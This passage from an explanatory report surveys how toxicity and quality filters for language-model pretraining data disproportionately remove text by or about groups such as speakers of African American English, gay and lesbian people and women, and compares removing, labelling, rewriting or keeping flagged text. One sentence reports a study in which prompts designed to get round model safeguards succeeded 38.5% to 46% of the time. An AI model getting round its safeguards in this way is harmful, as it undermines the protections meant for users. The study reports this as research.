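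The survey lists ten models whose reports mention no filtering strategy, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so they had no pretraining data of their own to filter. Reports on the large commercial models still tend not to mention a strategy.

Open projects from 2025 and 2026 are an exception, and their methods vary widely:

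- *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that filtering by web address removed roughly 1% of its pool of web pages. *FLUX* (2026) describes a similar filter, with strict, hard and soft word lists.
- *Apertus* (2025), on a Swiss multilingual model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages. The developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language.
- *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus whose developers moved 2.9 million high-scoring documents, about 0.8% of the total, into a separate public subset.
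- *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports the same approach for Hindi, with about 0.6% of documents set apart.

Publishing the removed documents is the most useful of these practices for an auditor, who can then read them and count whose writing they contain. A fixed quota like the one in Apertus removes the same share of documents however few are toxic. If only 1% of the documents in a language were toxic, at least four in five of those removed would be harmless. The developers also exempted two collections of educational pages because an earlier filter had already selected them. The exemption may be reasonable, but the results on quality filters are a reason to check it.

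*Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes that developers publish a "data safety report card" with the distribution of safety scores and the frequency of harmful phrases. The card describes the text that the model trains on, so it would need a section on the removed text to show a loss of coverage.

### Why classifiers make more mistakes on some groups' text

Toxicity classifiers learn from examples, and words for minorities appear unusually often in abusive comments. Suppose that 10% of all comments in a training set are toxic, but 30 of the 50 comments containing "gay" are toxic, or 60%. A classifier that learns this pattern will give a higher toxicity score to any text containing "gay", including the clinic's page if it has advice for gay men.

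Dixon and colleagues showed this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) with a classifier for comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. In slides from Google's Jigsaw unit, published by Data Council, an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was starting scored 0.82, and a plain definition of a Muslim scored 0.46.

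To correct this, Jigsaw added harmless text from Wikipedia articles that contained the same identity words. The 4,620 new examples enlarged the original set of 127,820 by under 4%. In the invented training set, adding 250 harmless comments with "gay" would lower the toxic share of comments containing that word from 60% to the average of 10%.

This remedy works only if the original labels are right. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that labels in several widely used datasets correlated with features of African American English. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. Adding more tweets in the dialect would not help if annotators also mislabelled those. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was in, the annotators became significantly less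 likely to call it offensive.

A test for one of these biases can miss the other. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares a classifier's scores across groups without fixing a threshold, using a large set of real comments labelled for the identities they mention. This would reveal that a classifier penalises comments about Black people, but not that it penalises comments written by Black people that mention no identity.

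### What newer classifiers have changed

Newer classifiers often learn from labels that a language model assigned after reading a whole passage. Arnett and colleagues used Llama 3.1 to label two million passages of historical text for five kinds of harm: racial, gender, religious and ability bias, and violence. Scores run from 0, for text that at most mentions a stereotype objectively, to 3, for text that promotes hatred or violence. When people labelled passages to check the model, they ignored slurs so that the labels would depend on what a passage expressed rather than on single words.

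Ability bias covers physical and mental disability, and a score of 1 is for text that only implies a biased belief. This classifier could therefore catch some stigmatising language without slurs, but it had few examples to learn from. Only about 2% of its training passages had an ability score above 0, compared with 36% for violence. Its rules for treating text are also lenient, since a passage that scores 2 for ability bias, meaning that it clearly expresses prejudice, counts as having no toxicity if it scores 0 for everything else.

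The developers of Apertus reused these labels and counted any text with a total score above 0 as toxic. Since violence accounts for most of the positive scores, their classifiers may have learned to detect descriptions of violence much better than they detect contempt for disabled people.

Labels from language models can also be badly wrong. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) checked a newer safety classifier that scores documents from 0 to 5. In a re-annotated sample, 85% of the documents scored 3 and 98% of those scored 4 received a lower score. The project kept the flagged documents and added written reflections to them, so false alarms did little harm. A developer who used the same scores to remove text would mostly lose documents that were harmless or milder than their scores suggested.

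It is unclear whether newer classifiers treat different groups more fairly. Mendu and colleagues report accuracy by type of harm, not by dialect or by the group a page is about. The Dolma paper compares scores across Reddit comments from different countries, but comparing national varieties of English is a poor substitute for testing on African American English.

### How unequal errors reduce coverage

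An invented example shows what a difference in error rates does to a corpus. Let t be the share of a group's texts that are toxic, r the share of toxic texts that the filter catches, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts that it removes by mistake. Then

share removed = t × r + (1 − t) × f.

Suppose that 1% of texts are toxic in each of two groups, A and B, and that the filter catches 90% of those. Its false-positive rate is 2% for group A and 6% for group B.

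| Per 100,000 texts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts removed | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless texts removed | 1,980 | 5,940 |
| Total removed | 2,880 (2.9%) | 6,840 (6.8%) |
| Harmless share of removed texts | 69% | 87% |

Both groups lose the same amount of toxic text, so the difference between them comes entirely from harmless texts removed by mistake. Even for group A, most of the removed texts are harmless, because harmless texts are 99 times as common as toxic ones. A filter can therefore have a low false-positive rate and still remove mostly harmless texts.

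The effect on the whole corpus is small. If group B wrote 5% of the texts before filtering, it would have written 4.8% of those that remain. The loss within a single subject can be much larger. If 8% of group B's texts were about sexual health and all the filter's mistakes were among them, it would remove about three-quarters of the group's writing on that subject.

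## Checking whose text a filter removes

The example of groups A and B assumed that the filter made more mistakes on group B's texts. To find out whether a real filter does this, a developer can run it on raw text and compare the results for different groups:

1. Sample raw text from before any filter has run, because an earlier filter may already have removed much of a group's writing.
2. Identify whom each text is by or about.
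3. Run the filter with the exact word list, version and threshold planned for the real corpus.
4. Compare removal rates. A group's removal rate is the number of its texts that the filter removes, divided by the number of its texts in the sample.
5. Have people read a random sample of the removed texts from each group.

A high removal rate can mean that the filter makes more mistakes on a group's texts or that more of those texts are toxic, so readers have to check the removed texts. The share of a group's texts removed by mistake is the group's removal rate multiplied by the share of its removed texts that readers find harmless.

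A filter's effect on a small group is hard to measure because the group's texts are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between removal rates of 2% and 4%, an auditor needs about 1,100 texts from each group. If one web page in 1,000 is in a group's dialect, the auditor has to search more than a million pages to find that many.

### Text by a group and text about it

An auditor should count text by members of a group separately from text about the group. A gay man's recipe blog, for example, belongs in the first count, and a straight law professor's article on same-sex marriage belongs in the second. The distinction matters because different filters affect the two kinds of text. A blocklist of sexual words mostly removes text about certain groups, while a classifier that mistakes a dialect for rudeness removes text by its speakers, whatever the subject.

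Text about a group is easier to find than text by a group, because an auditor can search for names and identity terms. Web pages rarely identify who wrote them, so studies of text by a group rely on a proxy, such as dialect, location or what writers say about themselves, and the accuracy of the results depends on how well that proxy identifies the group.

### The C4 blocklist

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the best-known check of this kind, compares versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. All the other filters were the same, so the blocklist accounts for the whole difference.

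The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so a blocklist removes a larger share of the text than of the pages.

To see what the removed documents were about, the researchers sorted 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, religion, law and infant care. Some clusters contained hate speech, so the other 69% of the documents were not all harmless.

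The researchers used dialect as a proxy for which group wrote a text. They estimated each document's most likely dialect with a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and census data on race for the places the tweets came from.

| Most likely dialect | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

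The blocklist was almost seven times as likely to remove documents in African American English (AAE) as those in White-aligned English. But AAE was already very rare. It made up 0.07% of documents after the blocklist, which implies about 0.11% before it. Switching off the blocklist would recover much of the lost AAE, but the corpus would still contain very little. Both versions of the corpus had also passed a language filter that kept only pages with a score of at least 0.99 for English, so the 42% doesn't include any AAE that the language filter had removed.

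For text about a group, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "European American". They measured how strongly each went together with removal, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log( share of documents with the term that the blocklist removed / share of all documents that it removed ).

If the blocklist removed 8% of all documents but 32% of those containing a term, the ratio would be 4 and the PMI, in base 2, would be 2. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest PMI scores, above terms for race and ethnicity. The paper gives no removal rates for these terms, so its results for "lesbian" and "gay" can't be compared directly with the 42% for AAE.

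The researchers also read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removed documents were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to catch, although 50 documents are too few for a precise estimate.

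The 22% is the harmless share of the removed documents, not the blocklist's false-positive rate. Suppose 1,000 pages mention "lesbian" and the blocklist removes 400, of which 88 (22%) are harmless. If the 600 remaining pages are all harmless, the blocklist has removed 88 of 688 harmless pages, a false-positive rate of 13%. To estimate that rate, an auditor has to read a sample of the remaining pages too.

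### Quality and language filters

Quality filters can also remove some groups' writing more than others'. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, better educated and more urban areas.

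Each factor had a modest effect. With the others held constant, doubling local home values raised a school's average score by one percentage point, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered more, with an opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than one about food. The scores also had little to do with accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same.

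In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used website authors' descriptions of themselves as the proxy. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the authors' occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. For most filters they simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so any group that lost much more than 10% stood out. A quality filter based on OpenWebText removed 31% of home inspectors' pages. When they instead kept only the highest-scoring 10%, the same filter kept 43% of game developers' pages.

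One language filter removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages repeated their English text in Chinese. On others, the software mistook the names of products, people or places for another language. The pages' subjects explain part of the gap, since many of the Eastern Asian websites sold equipment. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores on every language filter after the researchers controlled for subject and length.

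Lucy and colleagues note that removing a page isn't always bad for its author, who may not want a company to train on it. They did not study health conditions, but an auditor interested in stigma could adapt their method by searching "about" pages for phrases such as "in recovery" or "living with schizophrenia".

### African American English in twelve corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the C4 study's dialect classifier to look for AAE in 12 open corpora. In C4 they counted 447,032 AAE documents without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. This is slightly less than the 42% that Dodge and colleagues found, but still about six times the loss rate for White-aligned English.

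The researchers then had three native speakers of AAE, all with a background in linguistics, check the classifier's results on C4. The annotators found features of AAE in 45% of the documents to which the classifier gave a 50% to 60% probability of being AAE, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The classifier was trained on tweets, and on web pages it apparently often treated words about hip-hop as a sign of the dialect.

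The removal rate for real AAE is therefore uncertain. Suppose that 40% of the documents labelled AAE are correctly labelled. If the blocklist removed the mislabelled documents at the White-aligned rate of 6.2%, it would have to remove 96% of the real AAE to reach 42% overall. If it removed 60% of the mislabelled documents, perhaps because many were explicit song lists, the rate for real AAE would be 15%. If it removed 66% of the mislabelled documents, it would remove real AAE at about the same rate as White-aligned English.

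Grammar provides better evidence that the blocklist removes real AAE. Deas and colleagues used separate software to look for 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". All 17 were less frequent after the blocklist was applied, and leaving out "is", the most common feature beforehand, became far less common. A list of rappers' names contains no such grammar, so mislabelled lists can't easily explain this result. The filter may also affect some speakers of AAE more than others, because these features vary with region and class.

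The share of documents in African American English ranged across the corpora from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered. In FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered educational corpus used as a baseline, it was 0.0009%. The corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the difference is due to filtering.

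For a more direct test, the researchers ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of AAE and White Mainstream English pages from RedPajama-v2. On average, 13 of the 16 gave AAE pages lower scores, which made removal more likely. There are three reasons for caution:

- The comparison used average scores, and the number of pages that a filter removes depends on its threshold.
- The AAE pages were about a third shorter, and the quality filters in the two earlier studies mostly gave longer pages higher scores.
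- The test used pages that the dialect classifier labelled with at least 80% probability, the range in which the annotators had confirmed the fewest in C4.

When the researchers ran the filters on AAE from known sources, 11 of the 16 were more likely to keep conversation transcripts than song lyrics or tweets. Transcripts are the closest of the three to everyday speech, but few are online. A developer who wants more everyday AAE in a corpus may have to look for new sources as well as change the filter.

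More documents would not necessarily mean better coverage. Of the texts in filtered C4 that contained features of AAE, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-written, and others were posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell something. At least 12% of the documents labelled AAE overlapped with hip-hop lyrics.

The blocklist also did some of what its developers intended, since the annotators judged a larger share of the unfiltered texts than of the filtered ones to be stereotyped or inappropriate for a model to generate. Even in filtered C4, they judged 24.5% of texts stereotyped and 28.9% inappropriate, but both figures are rough because the annotators rarely agreed on which texts these were.

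### Seven filters and mentions of women

The benchmark by Stranisci and Hardmeier measures the effect of filters on text about people. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl, found the names of people, and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people with known gender and origin. An average sample contained 128,025 mentions, of which 27,477 (21.5%) were of women. The researchers then counted how many mentions each of seven filters removed.

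The table gives their removal rates for Western men and women. The last column is calculated from the rates and counts for all four groups in the study, which also included men and women of post-colonial origin.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Women's share of remaining mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 21.2% |
| HateBase | 0.4% | 0.5% | 21.4% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 21.5% |
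| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 21.4% |
| Wikipedia quality filter | 15.1% | 12.7% | 22.1% |
| OpenWebText quality filter | 44.6% | 33.1% | 24.7% |

The sexual-word blocklist was 1.8 times as likely to remove a mention of a Western woman as one of a Western man, which is evidence of unequal treatment. But it left about 97% of all mentions in place, so women's share of mentions, already small before filtering, fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%.

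A third figure, the total loss, can support the opposite conclusion. The OpenWebText quality filter removed a third of the text that mentioned women, or about 9,100 mentions per sample, compared with about 1,100 for the sexual-word blocklist. Women's share still rose to 24.7% because the filter removed even more mentions of men. An auditor who looked only at shares would miss this loss and conclude that the filter had improved the coverage of women.

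Occupations help explain the blocklist's result. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the mentions of Western women that the blocklists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it was not among the five most common before filtering. For Western men, the same five occupations were the most common both before filtering and among the removed mentions. Part of the gap between women and men therefore comes from filters removing pornography, as intended. The paper does not give the removal rate for women in other occupations, which would show how much of the gap remains.

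Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, so an auditor can't assume that a result for one toxicity classifier holds for another.

The Wikipedia quality filter left 93.5% of toxic sentences in place according to the paper's text, but 90.5% according to its table. By either figure, the filter did worse than random deletion.

The benchmark covers only people in the database. The database draws on Wikidata and Wikipedia and contains more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners. The benchmark provides little evidence about text on people who are not famous.

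### Four filters and three guardrails

In a June 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues ran four filters and three guardrail models on the same sentences from Common Crawl. They searched for words for genders and nationalities as well as named people, so the audit also covered text about people who are not famous. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, by the group mentioned. Cisgender means not transgender.

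| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| HateBase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

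The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails flag mentions of marginalised groups too often. Its figures support this for the guardrails, but for only one of the four filters, the sexual-word blocklist. HateBase and Dolma's classifier flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

According to the paper's methods, these percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they are not removal rates for raw text. They can differ between groups even when a filter removes the same share of each group's raw text. Suppose a blocklist flags 100 of 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 100 of 10,000 about cisgender people. The other filters flag 30 more sentences about transgender people and 106 more about cisgender people. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is then 100 of 130 (77%) for transgender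 people and 100 of 206 (49%) for cisgender people, almost exactly the figures in the table.

The real removal rates must be far lower than those in the table. The sexual-word blocklist flagged 61.4% of the audit's sentences about women, but in the seven-filter benchmark it removed only 3.0% to 4.2% of mentions of women from the same Common Crawl release.

The paper's numbers also don't fully match its description. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%. Either some unflagged sentences entered the calculation or a threshold changed partway through. Stranisci and colleagues could resolve this by publishing rates for all sentences that mention each group, flagged or not.

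The rate near 100% for Central America on three separate systems might mean that the systems react to the names of Central American countries, but it might also come from many near-identical pages, such as adverts for pornography. An auditor could check by removing near-duplicates and reading the remaining pages.

The two linguistics students who reviewed 500 of the sentences would have kept 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged and 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. They made the same decision 85% of the time, but they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, because both chose to keep most sentences.

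The extra cases of disagreement in their sample could have raised both percentages considerably. In an invented example, the systems agree on 90% of flagged sentences, and readers would keep half of those. Readers would keep 95% of the other 10%, where the systems disagree. The estimated share of flagged sentences that readers would keep would be 72.5% from a sample with equal numbers of each, but the true figure is 54.5%. Oversampling disagreement is a good way to find problems, but the auditor then has to weight the results by how common each kind of sentence is.

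The students most often kept a sentence because it contained practical information (76 sentences) or a political viewpoint (54). They found adverts for sexual services harder to judge. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as objects, but wanted to keep 22 others because removing them would make sex workers less visible. An auditor needs to give reviewers a rule for such text before they start, or the estimated error rate for a group will depend on who reads its sentences.

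## Choosing how much toxic text to remove before training

After an audit, a developer knows whose text a filter removes but still has to decide how much to remove. The options range from deleting all flagged text to keeping all of it.

| Option | What the developer does with flagged text | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Deletes it | Less toxic output by default | Lower coverage and poorer recognition of toxic text |
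| Remove less | Deletes only the highest-scoring pages, or only the toxic words | Less harmless text lost | More toxic output |
| Label | Keeps it but marks it as toxic, or doesn't train the model to write it | The model can learn to recognise toxic text without imitating it | The labels contain the classifier's mistakes |
| Rewrite | Has a language model reword it | Facts can stay in the corpus | Computing cost and changes in meaning |
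| Keep | Leaves it alone | Full coverage | Relies on later training, which anyone who downloads the model can undo |

Removing toxic text before training is still common. Beam's developers, for example, filtered "not safe for work" text out of its pretraining data and plan to add filters for individual harms, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Filtering at five thresholds

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports the main controlled experiment on this choice. The researchers trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on corpora that differed in their filters, age or sources. They tested toxicity filters on C4 without its blocklist and on the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, medical articles and web pages. They used Perspective API to score each document's toxicity from 0 to 1, then removed documents above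 one of five thresholds. They also tested C4's blocklist and an inverse filter, which removes only the least toxic documents.

To measure toxic output, the researchers had each model continue a set of prompts many times and scored the results with Perspective API. To measure recognition of toxic text, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested how well it separated toxic from harmless text. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on about 30 datasets. The table gives the results for C4 as average changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered text.

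| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Any with a blocklisted word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | Not given |

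A moderate filter, with a threshold of 0.7, reduced toxic output by about a quarter and recognition by only 1.6%. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 removed another 15% of the data and nearly tripled the loss of recognition. Even then, the model readily produced abuse. The share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 84.6% to 55.0%.

The blocklist reduced toxic output about as much as the 0.7 threshold but removed more data (21% against 14%). The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because Perspective API both filtered the training data and scored the output. Abuse it does not detect would stay in the training data and go uncounted in the results.

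The effect on question answering varied by subject. At a threshold of 0.5, scores fell by 4.2% on questions based on Wikipedia and 3.3% on biomedical ones, but by only 0.3% on common-sense questions. Biomedical scores had already fallen by 3.0% at a threshold of 0.9, which removed just 5% of the data. This may be because the filter flagged pages about sex or the body.

Longpre and colleagues note that having less data may explain the loss in question answering. The inverse filter is evidence against this, since it removed the least toxic 8% of the data and scores rose. But those documents may also be the least informative, so removing documents at random would have been a better control.

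Cost also limited the researchers to one training run per filter. Scores for unfiltered C4 on the same recognition dataset differ by up to 1.9 points between two of their results tables, so a small change on one dataset is weak evidence of a filter's effect. The decline in average recognition is more convincing because it occurred at every step from the loosest threshold to the strictest, on both C4 and the Pile.

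Filtering also harmed recognition of some toxic text more than others. With the strictest filter, scores on the hardest set of hate speech fell from 84.2 to 75.6, but scores on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. ToxiGen contains subtle toxicity such as stereotypes and microaggressions, so it is the closest of the datasets to stigmatising language. Heavy filtering apparently did little to reduce a model's ability to learn to recognise such text.

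Quality filters, by contrast, raised toxic output. Removing the documents least like Wikipedia and books increased it by 7% to 11%, but also improved question answering. Books may partly explain the increase, because those in the Pile were well written and unusually toxic. Developers who use both quality and toxicity filters should therefore measure toxic output after applying both.

Longpre and colleagues advise developers to protect a model's ability to recognise toxic text when pretraining it, and to reduce its toxic output later by other means. They did not test whether those later methods work better on a model that has seen more toxic text.

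### Why a model needs to see toxic text

A model learns to represent whatever helps it predict the next token. In an abusive thread, an insult often leads to an angry reply, so a model that recognises the insult will predict the reply better. If such threads are rare in the training text, distinguishing an insult from slang or a joke does little to improve the model's predictions.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, propose a more exact explanation. A model represents features of text, such as toxicity, as directions in its internal activations. It has more features than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. They measure the overlap of feature i as

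entanglement(i) = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that a feature's direction is independent of all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another feature's direction or its opposite.

In a tiny model with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data had high entanglement, and this entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of them. When a developer tries to suppress one feature, entanglement can cause others to be suppressed too. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with slang, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from slang.

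### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues then tested the idea on Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They used C4 as the clean text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, as the toxic text. They kept C4 constant at about 20 billion tokens and added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, up to 25%. They trained two models on each mixture.

To see how clearly the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained a probe on each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. A probe is a simple classifier that judges whether a text is toxic from the model's activations alone. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18) in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none. The gain was small, but more heads also reached high accuracy.

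To reduce toxic output, the researchers used steering, which shifts the activations of 30 chosen attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. More 4chan text in the training data generally made the output more toxic without steering, but with steering, toxicity was lowest in the model trained on 10% 4chan text. The table compares that model with the one trained without 4chan text on two sets of prompts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. Perplexity on ordinary web text, calculated here from the reported loss, shows how much steering damaged the model.

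| Steering | 4chan share | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| Weak | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| Weak | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| Medium | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 15.2 |
| Medium | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| Strong | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| Strong | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |

Steering damaged the 10% model more than the clean model at the same strength, so it is fairer to compare rows with similar perplexity. Perplexity was 17.3 for the 10% model with medium steering and 17.8 for the clean model with strong steering. At these settings, the 10% model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen texts, which may be why steering worked best on that test.

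The result also appeared with methods other than steering. Li and colleagues trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a common last step in training a chatbot. After this training, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the 10% model, with almost the same perplexity. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers produced a much smaller difference, 28.0 against 25.8.

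They also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to get round their safeguards. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model, a difference that could be due to chance.

### From one forum to a general rule

These results are a good reason not to assume that cleaner data makes a safer model, but no one should base a filter on the 10% figure. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the best share of toxic text by experiment. The best share varied even in their own tests, since preference training worked about equally well with 10% and 15%.

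These findings may not hold at larger scale. The 10% mixture contained roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan, whereas a modern corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain 10 billion toxic tokens even if only 0.1% were toxic. If a model needs a certain amount of toxic text rather than a certain share, a large corpus may contain enough even after fairly strict filtering. Larger models also have more dimensions for representing features separately, so entanglement may be less of a problem for them.

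The toxic text also came from a single forum, 4chan, whose posts differ from C4 in style as well as toxicity. They are short, informal and conversational. Adding posts from a polite forum as a comparison would have shown how much of the benefit came from style. A model trained on 4chan's insults may also learn nothing useful about less overt contempt, such as a doctor calling a patient "noncompliant".

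The experiment compared a heavily cleaned corpus with one to which the researchers had added abusive text. Most developers start from raw web text, which already contains some abuse, so the results are better evidence for loosening the filter than for collecting more abusive text.

### Removing words instead of pages

A developer can also remove less text by deleting only the toxic part of a page. For example, a 1,000-word page might contain a gay man's account of being harassed, including 20 words of quoted abuse. A filter that deletes the whole page removes 980 harmless words, so its precision, the share of deleted words that are abusive, is 2%. A filter that deletes 30 words, including all 20 abusive ones, has a precision of 67%.

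Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this approach on medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that a developer might want to remove. They wanted a model that knew little medicine but still knew biology. A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, training ignored the model's prediction errors on medical tokens, and in another the researchers also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

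For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did. Token filtering could also remove more medical ability. When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

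Replacing toxic text with a placeholder should help most on pages that quote abuse in order to discuss it. But toxic text is harder to locate than medical text, because "queer" can be an insult or a self-description, while "catheter" is almost always a medical word. With a placeholder, an article about harassment would also no longer show what the harassers said.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with placeholders for the filtered tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions more often. This seems to conflict with the loss of recognition that Longpre and colleagues found. Rathi and Radford suggest that their model only had to separate words it had been trained on from words it had not. In support of this, their filtered models could tell medicine from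 other subjects but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Separating words this way would not work for toxicity, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless text.

They also found that a very low threshold can make up for an inaccurate classifier if the model is large enough, because the model can learn the harmless skills from whatever text remains. But if the text comes from a small group, there may be too little left to learn from.

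### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, kept toxic text in the corpus but changed how the model learns from it. In the simplest version of their method, the training loss is

loss = −Σ (1 − tᵢ) × log p(token i | all earlier tokens),

where tᵢ is 1 for a toxic token and 0 for any other. A toxic token adds nothing to the loss, so training doesn't reward the model for writing it. The token stays visible, however, and the model has to make sense of it to predict the harmless tokens that follow.

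The researchers applied this method to the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo 1B's training, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. The resulting model recognised toxic comments better than a model trained in the ordinary way on the same documents, and its output was less toxic. A third model saw only the harmless sentences from those documents and did not get better at recognising toxicity. Exposure to toxic text therefore probably explains the improvement, since familiarity with Reddit does not.

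This method only partly preserves coverage. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless text, the model still reads it but does not learn to write like it. A dialect that the classifier often flags would be easier for the model to understand than to produce.

### Rewriting

Rewriting is meant to remove the abuse from a page and keep the information. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) rewrote highly toxic conversation logs and found that models could learn useful facts from the rewritten text without producing toxic text. They estimate that rewriting takes, at worst, about a third as much computation as training a model on the same data. Smaller models can do the rewriting with less computation, and a developer can reuse the rewritten corpus for later models.

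A rewrite can also lose the facts it was supposed to keep. *Safety Pretraining* gives an example that begins with the caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption says that two of the Black victims are still hanging while a third lies on the ground, and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that lynchings were hurtful and connected to racism. This keeps only a vague version of a piece of Black history that a filter would have deleted. The printed part leaves out the city, the year, the number of victims and the souvenirs, and it adds trees that the caption does not mention.

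Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, try to stay closer to the original. Their software produces several rewrites of a text and picks the one with the highest score, where

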